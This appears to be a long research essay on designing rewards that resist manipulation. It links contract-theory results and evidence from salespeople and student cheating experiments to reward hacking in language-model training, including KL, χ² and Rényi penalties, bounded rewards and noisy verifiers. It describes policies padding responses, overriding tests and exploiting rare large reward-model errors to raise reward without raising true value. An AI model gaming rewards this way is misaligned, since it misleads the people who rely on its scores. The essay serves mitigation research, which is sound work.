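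### Three rewards and one set of scores

Suppose people's honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone can inflate their score by z points at a cost of 0.001·z². Everyone knows the reward rule and their own honest score, and inflated scores can exceed 100.

A linear reward pays 0.01 per point, so people inflate their scores until another point would cost more than that. The marginal cost of inflating a score by z points is 0.002·z, so everyone adds 5 points, spending 0.025 to gain 0.05.

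If a bonus of 1 for any score of 50 or more replaces the linear reward, people who already have at least 50 leave their scores alone. Anyone below 50 either inflates to exactly 50 or does nothing. Inflating by z points is worthwhile as long as 0.001·z² is less than 1, which means up to 31.6 points. Everyone with an honest score between 18.4 and 50 therefore inflates, by 15.8 points on average. The average across the whole population is 5 points, the same as under the linear reward.

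Under the linear reward, everyone gains the same 5 points, so their ranking doesn't change and a designer who knows the cost can subtract those points. The cutoff passes 81.6% of people when only 50% deserve it. People also waste an average of 0.105 each on inflation under the cutoff, about four times as much as under the linear reward, because a few large manipulations cost more than many small ones under this cost function. A flat reward induces neither inflation nor improvement.

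A high cutoff makes the passes even less reliable. At 90, only 10% of people deserve to pass, but another 31.6% inflate their scores to pass, so about three passes in four are undeserved. The designer could correct for inflation by raising the cutoff. To pass exactly those with an honest score of 50 or more, she could set it at 81.6, which nobody below 50 would find worth reaching. The people between 50 and 81.6 would then have to inflate their scores to get a pass they deserve, and average inflation would still be 5 points.

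### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption while keeping the others the same. "Undeserved passes" is the share of all people who get the bonus despite having an honest score below 50.

| Assumption | Average inflation, linear reward | Average inflation, cutoff at 50 | Undeserved passes, cutoff at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 5 | 31.6% |
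| Scores lie only in 0–15 and 85–100 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Inflating also has a fixed cost of 0.03 | 0 | 4.85 | 31.1% |
| Each point costs 0.02, however many | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Half the people inflate at a quarter of the cost | 12.5 | 8.75 | 40.8% |

The cutoff works best when it falls in a wide gap between scores. The nearest person below the cutoff of 50 has 15 points, and inflating their score enough to reach it would cost 1.225, which is more than the bonus of 1. The midpoint cutoff between quality classes works the same way, but here the placement needn't be exact, since any cutoff from 47 to 85 would work. The size of the bonus matters more. If the designer doubles it to 2, inflating a score by up to 44.7 points becomes worthwhile, and about a third of the population starts doing so.

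A small fixed cost favours the linear reward. Inflating by 5 points brings a net gain of only 0.025 under that reward, so a fixed cost of 0.03 deters everyone. Under the bonus, almost everyone who inflated before still gains by doing so. But the linear reward's advantage is fragile here, because raising its slope from 0.01 to 0.011 lifts the net gain just above the fixed cost, and everyone then inflates by 5.5 points.

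When some people can inflate their scores more easily than others, the linear reward can rank them in the wrong order. Those who inflate more easily add 20 points and the others add 5, so an honest 60 can become 80 while an honest 70 becomes 75. In pairs with one person of each type, the linear reward puts the wrong person ahead about 14% of the time. The cutoff does so less than 2% of the time, but mostly because it gives both people the same reward. Raising the cutoff to 81.6 no longer corrects for inflation, since people who inflate more easily can now reach it from an honest score of 18.4.

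This assumes that the person or model being scored knows how far it is from the cutoff. A coding agent that runs the tests as it works may know this, but a policy that answers in one go usually doesn't. Suppose the cutoff is 50, the policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it pads every response, adding 5 points. Its pass rate rises from 50% to 55%, so its average reward rises by 0.05, the same as under the linear reward. For such a policy, the cutoff neither reduces the incentive to pad nor concentrates it on responses just below the cutoff. If the policy's scores instead lie only in 0–15 and 85–100, the same padding doesn't raise its reward under the cutoff.

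### When each point of manipulation costs the same

The row with a constant cost per point illustrates a general result. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) studies an entrepreneur whose pay depends on the profit a financier observes. The entrepreneur chooses how hard to work, sees the true profit, and can then secretly borrow money and add it to the business. He can also destroy profit at no cost, so the contract cannot pay him less for a higher profit.

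If an agent paid on profit can borrow any amount at an interest rate r, each unit by which he inflates profit costs him 1 + r. The best contract then induces no manipulation. Under that contract, pay has no jumps and never rises by more than 1 + r for each unit of profit.

The proof replaces any contract that rewards manipulation with one that pays the entrepreneur directly what he would have kept after manipulating. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the contract pays a bonus of 30 at a profit of 100. If true profit is 90, the entrepreneur borrows 10 to reach 100, owes 11 and is left with 19 of the bonus. The financier receives 100 and pays out 30, keeping 70. If the contract instead paid 19 at a profit of 90, the entrepreneur would do equally well without borrowing, and the financier would keep 71. Making the same change at every profit level replaces the jump in pay with a gradual increase,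 which starts at a profit of about 73 and adds 1.1 for each further unit of profit. The entrepreneur works as hard as before because he ends up with the same amount at every level of true profit.

A policy pays no interest, but a designer can impose a constant penalty instead. If each sentence of padding adds 2 points to a score, and the reward is 0.01 per point, a penalty of more than 0.02 per sentence means that padding lowers the total reward. The penalty also discourages useful sentences that add less reward than it subtracts. Reducing the reward per point instead would not work under group relative policy optimization, which divides the change back out.

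### When larger manipulations cost disproportionately more

With convex costs, where each further point costs more than the last, preventing all manipulation can be a mistake. Suppose again that inflating a score by z points costs 0.001·z², and that honest scores can only be 20, 35 or 50. Inflating by 15 points then costs 0.225, and inflating by 30 costs 0.9. A designer who wants no manipulation can let the reward rise by at most 0.225 at each of the two steps, or 0.45 in total. If she accepts that people at 35 will claim 50, she can make the reward for 50 up to 0.9 higher than the reward for 20. When few people score 35, this doubles the incentive for honest improvement and causes very little manipulation.

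Lauzier proves that there is always some convex cost of manipulation for which the best contract tolerates manipulation. The result assumes that a higher profit is always stronger evidence of effort, and that a manipulation-proof contract would induce less effort than would be best if manipulation were impossible. The contract in the proof pays nothing until profit reaches a cutoff, where pay jumps. The proof raises the cost of manipulation until almost nobody is close enough to the cutoff for manipulation to be worthwhile, while the bonus still motivates effort. It does not show how common such cases are.

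Lauzier concludes that manipulation is "often a necessary evil", and doubts that anyone can measure how much of it is worth tolerating. To measure this, an economist would have to observe the effort and manipulation that the financier can't see. Researchers who train policies are in a better position, since they can build environments such as Countdown-Code and compute true value separately.

Povel and Strobl (2023), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, find that a contract that invites selective manipulation can make a report more informative about effort. This could happen if the people who inflate their results are mostly those who worked hard but were unlucky. I see no reason to expect that pattern from gradient training, which reinforces whatever raised the reward.

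### When small lies are cheap

In the example with three scores, the designer could prevent all manipulation and still reward improvement. This becomes harder as the number of possible scores grows. If honest scores can take every whole number from 20 to 50, a manipulation-proof reward can rise by only 0.001 at each of the 30 steps, or 0.03 in total. If the measure is continuous, the reward can't rise at all.

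Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, conclude that when a manager reports the firm's profits, the owner does best to pay bonuses on reports she knows are inflated. Larger lies cost the manager more, but the first small lie costs nothing at the margin, so any bonus that rises with reported profit induces some lying. Only a lump sum prevents this, and a lump sum gives the manager no reason to work.

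In the worked example, true profit lies between 0 and 1. Effort a raises average profit to a/(1 + a) and costs a³/3, and inflating the report by e costs e²/2. If the owner could observe everything, effort would be 0.618 and the surplus after all costs would be 0.303. When she sees only the report and the manager owns no shares, the best contract brings effort of 0.379 and a surplus of 0.230. The cost of lying accounts for about 0.026 of the difference, and most of the rest comes from lower effort. A lump sum would prevent the lying, but effort and surplus would both fall to zero.

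The best bonus in this example follows a curve that is flat at both ends of the scale and steepest at a reported profit of about 0.72, which is what a manager with a true profit of 0.37 reports. The curve is specific to the example's assumptions, but it shows that linear and step rewards are not the only options.

Shares help because their value depends on true profit. If the manager owns half the firm, the bonus can be flatter, effort rises to 0.505 and the surplus reaches 0.290. The closest equivalent in training would be a second reward based on a more trustworthy check, like the correct-answer rewards that Cheng and colleagues gave on a tenth of their problems.

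The KL penalty is almost zero for a very small move away from the reference model, and this is the property that produces Crocker and Slemrod's result. Suppose the reference model pads 10% of its responses and padding earns an extra 0.05. Padding 11% instead would raise the average reward by 0.0005, while the penalty at β = 0.04 would be only about 0.00002. The best policy under this reward and penalty pads 28% of its responses. Cutting the reward's slope to a fifth reduces that to 12.5%, but the share stays at 10% only if padding earns nothing, as with a flat reward or a cutoff that padding cannot help any response reach.

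### Evidence from sales

Companies give salespeople and executives deadlines as well as targets, so manipulation should show up in the timing of sales. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for this pattern in manufacturing firms. Sales were lower at the beginning of the fiscal year and higher at the end than in the middle, beyond the usual calendar-year variation. Prices also moved with the fiscal year.

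This fits the theory, since a linear commission would give salespeople little reason to care when the fiscal year ended. But manipulation and effort could both produce this pattern. Some salespeople may bring next year's orders forward, which adds little for the firm, while others may work harder as the deadline approaches, and Oyer's explanation includes both.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software vendor that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as their sales rose. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered almost 8,000 deals, worth about $350,000 on average, by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount the salesperson gave to close it when it would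 earn the most commission.

Cutoffs can give salespeople a large incentive to shift sales between quarters. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) describes a typical schedule with a rate of 5% for sales of $500,000 in a quarter and 8% for $1 million. If each rate applies to all of that quarter's sales, a salesperson who sells $500,000 in each of two quarters earns $50,000. She would earn $80,000 if all the sales fell in one quarter, so she can gain by offering a customer a discount to change the purchase date, even if the discount costs her employer far more than it costs her.

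Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them, and that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue. One reader of Kwak's article, with 25 years in the industry, blamed managers who press for deals at the end of each quarter and have to approve large discounts. That may explain some of the discounting, but pressure from managers would presumably affect the whole sales team, whereas Larkin's calculation uses each salesperson's own gain from a deal.

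The 6–8% is the revenue lost under the commission scheme and leaves out any benefit. Kwak points out that the scheme may make salespeople work harder, perhaps enough to offset that loss. The schedule also curves upwards over a wide range, so the study is better evidence against steeply rising pay than against a single cutoff.

*Bonuses versus commissions*, a field study at one firm, compares the two kinds of pay more directly. The bonus plan produced lower short-term revenue and more manipulation of timing than the commission plan, but the commission plan led workers to neglect tasks that earned them nothing. The researchers explain that workers who have met the quota for a bonus can attend to other tasks without losing pay. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model gives a reason to value this effect, although it appears only after workers reach the cutoff.

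Little of this timing behaviour applies to a policy that training rewards separately for each response. An agent on a long task with several scored stages could learn something similar, such as rushing unfinished work into a stage that is about to be scored. But the sales data come from people who understood their pay plan in advance. A policy would have to discover the useful timing by chance during training, and the data don't show how often that would happen. The effect of a bonus on unmeasured work may apply more easily. Once every response in a group passes, a pass/fail reward stops training the policy to raise the measure, whereas a linear reward continues to do so even if quality suffers elsewhere.

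### Targets, tournaments and piece rates in the laboratory

Researchers have to infer manipulation from timing and prices in sales data, but Cadsby, Song and Tapon could count it directly in their experiment for *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* They asked 158 students at a Canadian university to make words from sets of letters in seven one-minute rounds. Another student marked each workbook and returned it to its owner, who could correct the marking before reporting a score for each round and collecting the money. Nobody audited the reports. The researchers had secretly given each student a unique set of letters in an extra round, so they could later match reports to workbooks without knowing anyone's name.

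Each student worked under one of three pay schemes. The piece rate paid $0.40 a word. The target scheme paid $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, the same as nine words earned at the piece rate. The tournament paid $3.60 for each round in which a student performed at or above the session's 85th percentile.

| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per student | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
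| Falsely claimed words per student | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
| Students who over-claimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

Students produced about the same number of words under each scheme, but falsely claimed nearly three times as many under the target. They were also more likely to cheat when they were close to the target. Each further word a student needed reduced the estimated odds of cheating by about 77%. The model with a cutoff predicts this pattern if people are more reluctant to tell larger lies, though here the reluctance comes mostly from guilt.

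The difference is less certain on a stricter measure. Some students under the target scheme claimed words that earned them nothing, such as reporting eight words instead of seven. When Cadsby and colleagues counted only over-claims that overruled a correct marking and could earn money, they found 0.50 words per eligible round under the target and 0.18 under the piece rate (p = 0.057). They also ran only one session for each scheme, so differences between the sessions themselves could have affected the comparison.

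The tournament also had a cutoff, but it produced no more cheating than the piece rate. Students could not know what score they needed, and any cheating came at the expense of other students instead of the researchers. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered more. Hiding a cutoff would not remove the incentive to inflate scores. Drawing the cutoff at random between 0 and 100 for each response would make the average reward linear in the score again, just as running one randomly chosen test does.

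The experiment supports the idea that a jump in reward makes small lies near it more attractive to a policy, at least when the policy knows its score and the cutoff. The amounts measured in the students do not apply to a policy, because the students decided for themselves whether to cheat, and many held back although nobody would have caught them. We can also learn little from seven rounds about what thousands of training updates would do.

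Cheating was more concentrated under the piece rate, where one student made 38 of the 79 false claims (48%), than under the target scheme, where the worst cheat made only 13% of the total. Cadsby and colleagues show theoretically that a piece rate can produce more cheating than a target if guilt is high for any lie but rises slowly with its size. Someone who would feel $5 worth of guilt about any lie would not cheat for a $3.60 bonus, but might claim 20 extra words at $0.40 each, for a total of $8. Overriding a test is similar in that a perfect score takes no more code than a slightly better one.

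## Whether a simplified reward can be guaranteed safe to optimise

Evidence about salespeople and students can only suggest how much manipulation a reward will cause. A designer might hope instead for a simple reward that is guaranteed never to rise while true value falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when such rewards exist. They considered two natural ways to simplify a reward: leaving out some of what the designer wants, and ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, as a coarse reward does.

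### Hackable and unhackable rewards

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless. Any change that raises the reward adds at least one clean room and gives up at most the kitchen, so the owner is no worse off. If only the attic earns a reward, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

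Ignoring fine distinctions can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding the robot 1 for each room is safe, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than by cleaning the kitchen.

For a policy π, let J₁(π) be average true value and J₂(π) average reward. The reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

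J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable if there are not. A tie does not count as a reversal. A simplification has to meet a stricter standard. It never reverses the order of two policies, it gives equal rewards to policies of equal true value, and it also gives equal rewards to at least two policies whose true values differ.

The harmless examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room some of the time, the reward that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a reward of 1 and a true value of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, has a lower reward of 0.9 but a higher true value of 1.9.

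### Why almost no simplified reward qualifies

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that assign probabilities to actions), a reward is unhackable only if either it or the true value is constant across policies, or if the two rank every policy identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. A reward that ranks every policy correctly has not simplified anything, so no useful simplification is unhackable over this set of policies.

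The reason is that average reward is linear in how often each state and action occurs. If F(s, a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A small change in these frequencies therefore changes average reward and average true value at fixed rates. Unless the two sets of rates are proportional, some small change raises one average and lowers the other. Switching between stochastic policies can produce small changes in every possible direction. This is still true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, so excluding bad or erratic policies does not avoid the result.

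A finite list of policies has gaps, and Skalse and colleagues show that such a list allows a reward that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and stops when a pair is tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant along that line.

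The exceptions may allow very little simplification. Skalse and colleagues examined all four deterministic policies in an environment with two states and two actions. For each possible ranking of the four, only one pair could receive the same reward without making the reward constant.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the question to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even if the reward is correct, errors in the model can reverse the ranking of two policies. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward for a finite set of policies do not prevent them.

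### Coarse outcomes and mixed policies

A reward can group outcomes correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a response can be wrong, adequate or excellent, with true values of 0, 1 and 1.5, and the coarse reward is 0, 1 and 1. For single responses, this reward never reverses the true order. But a policy produces a mixture of responses:

| Policy | Average true value | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
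| Excellent 70% of the time, wrong 30% | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Adequate 80% of the time, wrong 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the reward and lowers true value. The reward has only two levels, but a policy's average reward can take any value between them.

Deterministic policies have the same problem if they have to answer several prompts. With four prompts, three excellent answers and one wrong answer have a total true value of 4.5 and a reward of 3, while four adequate answers have a total true value of 4 and a reward of 4.

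The harm is limited, though. A policy that always earns the full reward never gives a wrong answer, so its true value is at least 1, compared with a maximum of 1.5. Average true value can never be lower than average reward here. If the policy starts with a true value of 0.9, any policy with an average reward above 0.9 is therefore an improvement. This holds only if the levels are correct. If some wrong responses can earn a 1, a policy with full reward could have a true value of 0.

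### How much a designer should worry

The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but a hackable reward may still work well. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is also no reason to prefer a finer reward, because a linear reward on an imperfect measure is hackable too.

One reason is that a single reversed pair of policies rules out a guarantee, however unlikely training is to visit both. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a reward that ignores the climate does little harm. They suggest that a weaker definition could ignore reversals that lose less than ε of true value. In the three-outcome example, no reversal loses more than 0.5, so a designer who could accept that loss would have a guarantee under that definition.

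Training can still produce a reversal. The equation from Shang and colleagues for a policy that treats each output separately shows this when the policy starts with 69% adequate answers, 30% excellent ones and 1% wrong ones. Adequate and excellent answers earn the same reward, but training strengthens the adequate ones more because they are more common. At first, for each percentage point that wrong answers lose, excellent ones lose about five and adequate ones gain about six. Average reward rises while true value falls slowly from 1.14, though true value can't drop below 0.99 as long as the reward keeps rising.

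*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that as optimisation strengthens, true value either moves in one direction or reverses only once, at a hacking threshold. A designer could then stop at the threshold. But this result is too strong if true value only has to be bounded, as the paper states. For example, if stronger optimisation shifts a bell curve of scores upwards, and true value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases, then average true value also reverses repeatedly.

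Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who keep optimising rewards have to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy partly limits both, and it allows a weaker guarantee.

### Guarantees relative to a starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare policies with one base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, rather than comparing every pair of policies with each other. They require only that the reward has a positive correlation r with true value over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call the reward hackable if a policy that maximises it has lower true value than the base policy.

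In one of their environments, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic, and the reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed learns to block the on-ramps, which lets motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The correlation no longer holds because it was observed among human drivers, who almost never stop on a ramp permanently.

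Their main theorem limits how far this can go:

[J₁(π) − J₁(base)] ÷ σ₁ ≥ (1/r) × { [J₂(π) − J₂(base)] ÷ σ₂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of true value and reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to state-action pairs have moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each pair's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The theorem applies only to policies that keep to pairs the base policy sometimes visits.

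The bound is close to the actual gain for the three-outcome reward. If the base policy gives each kind of answer a third of the time, the policy's true value is 0.83 and the correlation is 0.94. For a policy that always gives adequate answers, χ² is 2 and the bound guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.16, compared with an actual gain of 0.17.

A pass/fail reward on a single prompt has a further advantage. A positive correlation means that the base policy's passes are better than its failures on average, so a designer who samples from the base policy and keeps only the passes is certain to raise average true value. Training gives no such assurance, because it can concentrate on one unusual kind of pass. (If the correlation is zero or negative, as it may be when most passes are false, even the sampling method has no guarantee.)

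Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by subtracting λ√χ² from the reward, with λ = σ₂√(1 − r²). In the three-outcome example, λ is about 0.15. If the base policy also produced a false pass once in a million attempts, a trained policy that always produced it would have a √χ² of about 1,000 and a penalty of about 154. The KL penalty for the same behaviour, at β = 0.04, would be 0.55. But the χ² penalty would be just as large for an equally rare honest solution.

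They apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as to its choice of actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two versions of the penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers once, but differ for an agent that takes many steps.

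The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
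| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in every environment. Training with the χ² penalty did better than the base policy in every environment, although it recovered little of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation. For the language model, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, and the "true" reward came from a larger reward model. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

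### Disputes about the weaker guarantee

The bound prevents a loss but does not guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the base policy on both reward and true value, yet the bound never rises above zero. They argue from their experiments that such cases are not typical.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found similar cases in four small gridworlds. The researchers trained a safe policy, a hacking policy and a third policy on the true reward, then looked for a penalty strength that ranked the third above the other two. With a √χ² penalty and one method of turning learned values into policies, a suitable strength existed for all ten training seeds in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With another method, one existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four gridworlds. In many cases,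 a penalty strong enough to suppress the hacking policy also suppressed the policy trained on the true reward. The test covered only these three policies, so a smaller improvement on the safe policy may still have been possible.

Designers also have to estimate r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a value of r and trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with it. Across five environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and also higher average reward under a large range of correlations. The protection still depends on not assuming too high a correlation.

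*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the reward instead of penalising the policy. It proves that a policy optimal for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. The guarantee holds only in the weaker sense, because the repaired reward can still rank other pairs of policies wrongly.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The usual KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as the true value plus an error. They show that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

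Suppose the base policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could produce scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, which would add at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15. If it instead produced scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses, it would gain at least as much reward, and the divergence would be about 0.002. A policy that produces larger and rarer errors can therefore have an arbitrarily small KL penalty while its reward stays high. Almost all its responses are the same as before, so the true value hardly changes.

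The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If scores exceed t with probability e^(−t), the KL divergence for the same gain stays near 10 no matter how rare the responses are.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error and true value are independent and both have light tails. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but it is large for mediocre responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings true value back to the average.

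Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models, using random text and text from a language model. The scores mostly appeared close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually well with Starling 7B, a medium-sized reward model. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed larger errors. These results also don't show that light-tailed reward models are safe. Earlier work found that training against small reward models eventually reduced true value, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on true value.

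*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large changes in probability. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). In the example above, moving from scores over 1,000 to scores over 100,000 raises the order-2 divergence from 11.5 to 16.1, whereas KL falls almost to zero. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In the experiments, higher orders kept the reward more closely aligned with a separate "gold" reward than KL did.

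### What a bounded reward changes

Designers can also avoid the heavy-tail problem by bounding the reward, which a pass/fail reward does automatically. If rewards run from 0 to 1, manipulating 0.01% of responses can add at most 0.0001 to the average. A policy has to manipulate often to gain much, so a reviewer who reads a few hundred responses is likely to see the manipulation. A bound doesn't rule out ordinary hacking, because frequent manipulation may still increase the average reward.

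The bound has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the designer averages unbounded scores first and then applies a bounded function, a policy can get almost the maximum reward through a few enormous scoring errors. The KL penalty favours policies that do this and leave the rest of their behaviour unchanged.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards on Gemma2-2B, a small language model. Lowering the cap on the reward model's score reduced hacking. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference response and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Moving from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but moving from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy can therefore learn quickly at first but earns little extra reward for raising an already high score.

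After each policy had made one pass through the training data, another language model compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After adjustment for length, the sigmoid policy won 70.8% of comparisons and the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1%. Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, but clipping them to within one standard deviation of the running mean gave 0.0%. One likely reason is that the clipping limits rise with the policy's scores, so the policy can keep gaining by inflating them. With rescaling, each point is worth less as the range widens. The sigmoid helped less under group relative policy optimization, which does not use a critic (a second network that predicts rewards). Fu and colleagues think much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the critic.

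Bounding rewards can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains or losses may determine the result. Suppose a strategy makes 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. It loses about 9 a day on average, but if rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

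## How pass/fail rewards fare when a false pass is possible

Most score inflation doesn't change a pass/fail reward, but a false pass gets the same reward as a correct answer. Every practical verifier makes some mistakes, and many of these mistakes do little harm to training. The damage depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the same mistake again.

### Random errors

Two numbers describe a verifier's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study errors that occur at random, so that every incorrect response has the same chance of passing and every correct one has the same chance of failing. The direction of training then depends only on

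J = TPR − FPR

A correct response earns TPR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR, so J (TPR − FPR) is the average extra reward for being correct. If J is positive, training makes correct responses more common. If it is zero, training favours neither, and if it is negative, incorrect responses come to dominate. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

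In their analysis of group relative policy optimization, the probability p of an incorrect answer falls at the rate

η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

That estimate is too simple for hard prompts, because errors also change σ. Suppose a lenient verifier passes every correct answer and half the incorrect ones, while a strict verifier passes half the correct answers and no incorrect ones. J is 0.5 for both. By the formula above, if the policy solves a prompt half the time, it learns at 58% of the normal speed with either verifier. But if it solves the prompt 1% of the time, it learns at 71% of the normal speed with the strict verifier and only 10% with the lenient one,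 because nearly all the answers the lenient verifier passes are wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a similar difference in Rad and colleagues' experiments. At a J of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives (correct answers that failed) and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 when trained without errors, so even errors that look harmless can lower the score when the training budget is fixed.

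Ordinary verifiers usually have a positive J. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50. Policies can often learn with a much lower J. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the same benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

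### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows the error rates can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write ρ₀ for the false-positive rate and ρ₁ for the false-negative rate. They require ρ₀ + ρ₁ to be less than 1, which is the same as requiring TPR to exceed FPR. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

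(r − ρ₀) ÷ (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

When ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Correct responses then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the designer needs good estimates of both rates, and the correction magnifies noise when the rates add to nearly 1.

The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It gives each response a weight of ρ₁ after a pass and ρ₁ − 1 after a failure, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The weights average 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones, so training improves the policy by making incorrect responses less likely. Cai and colleagues estimated ρ₁ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

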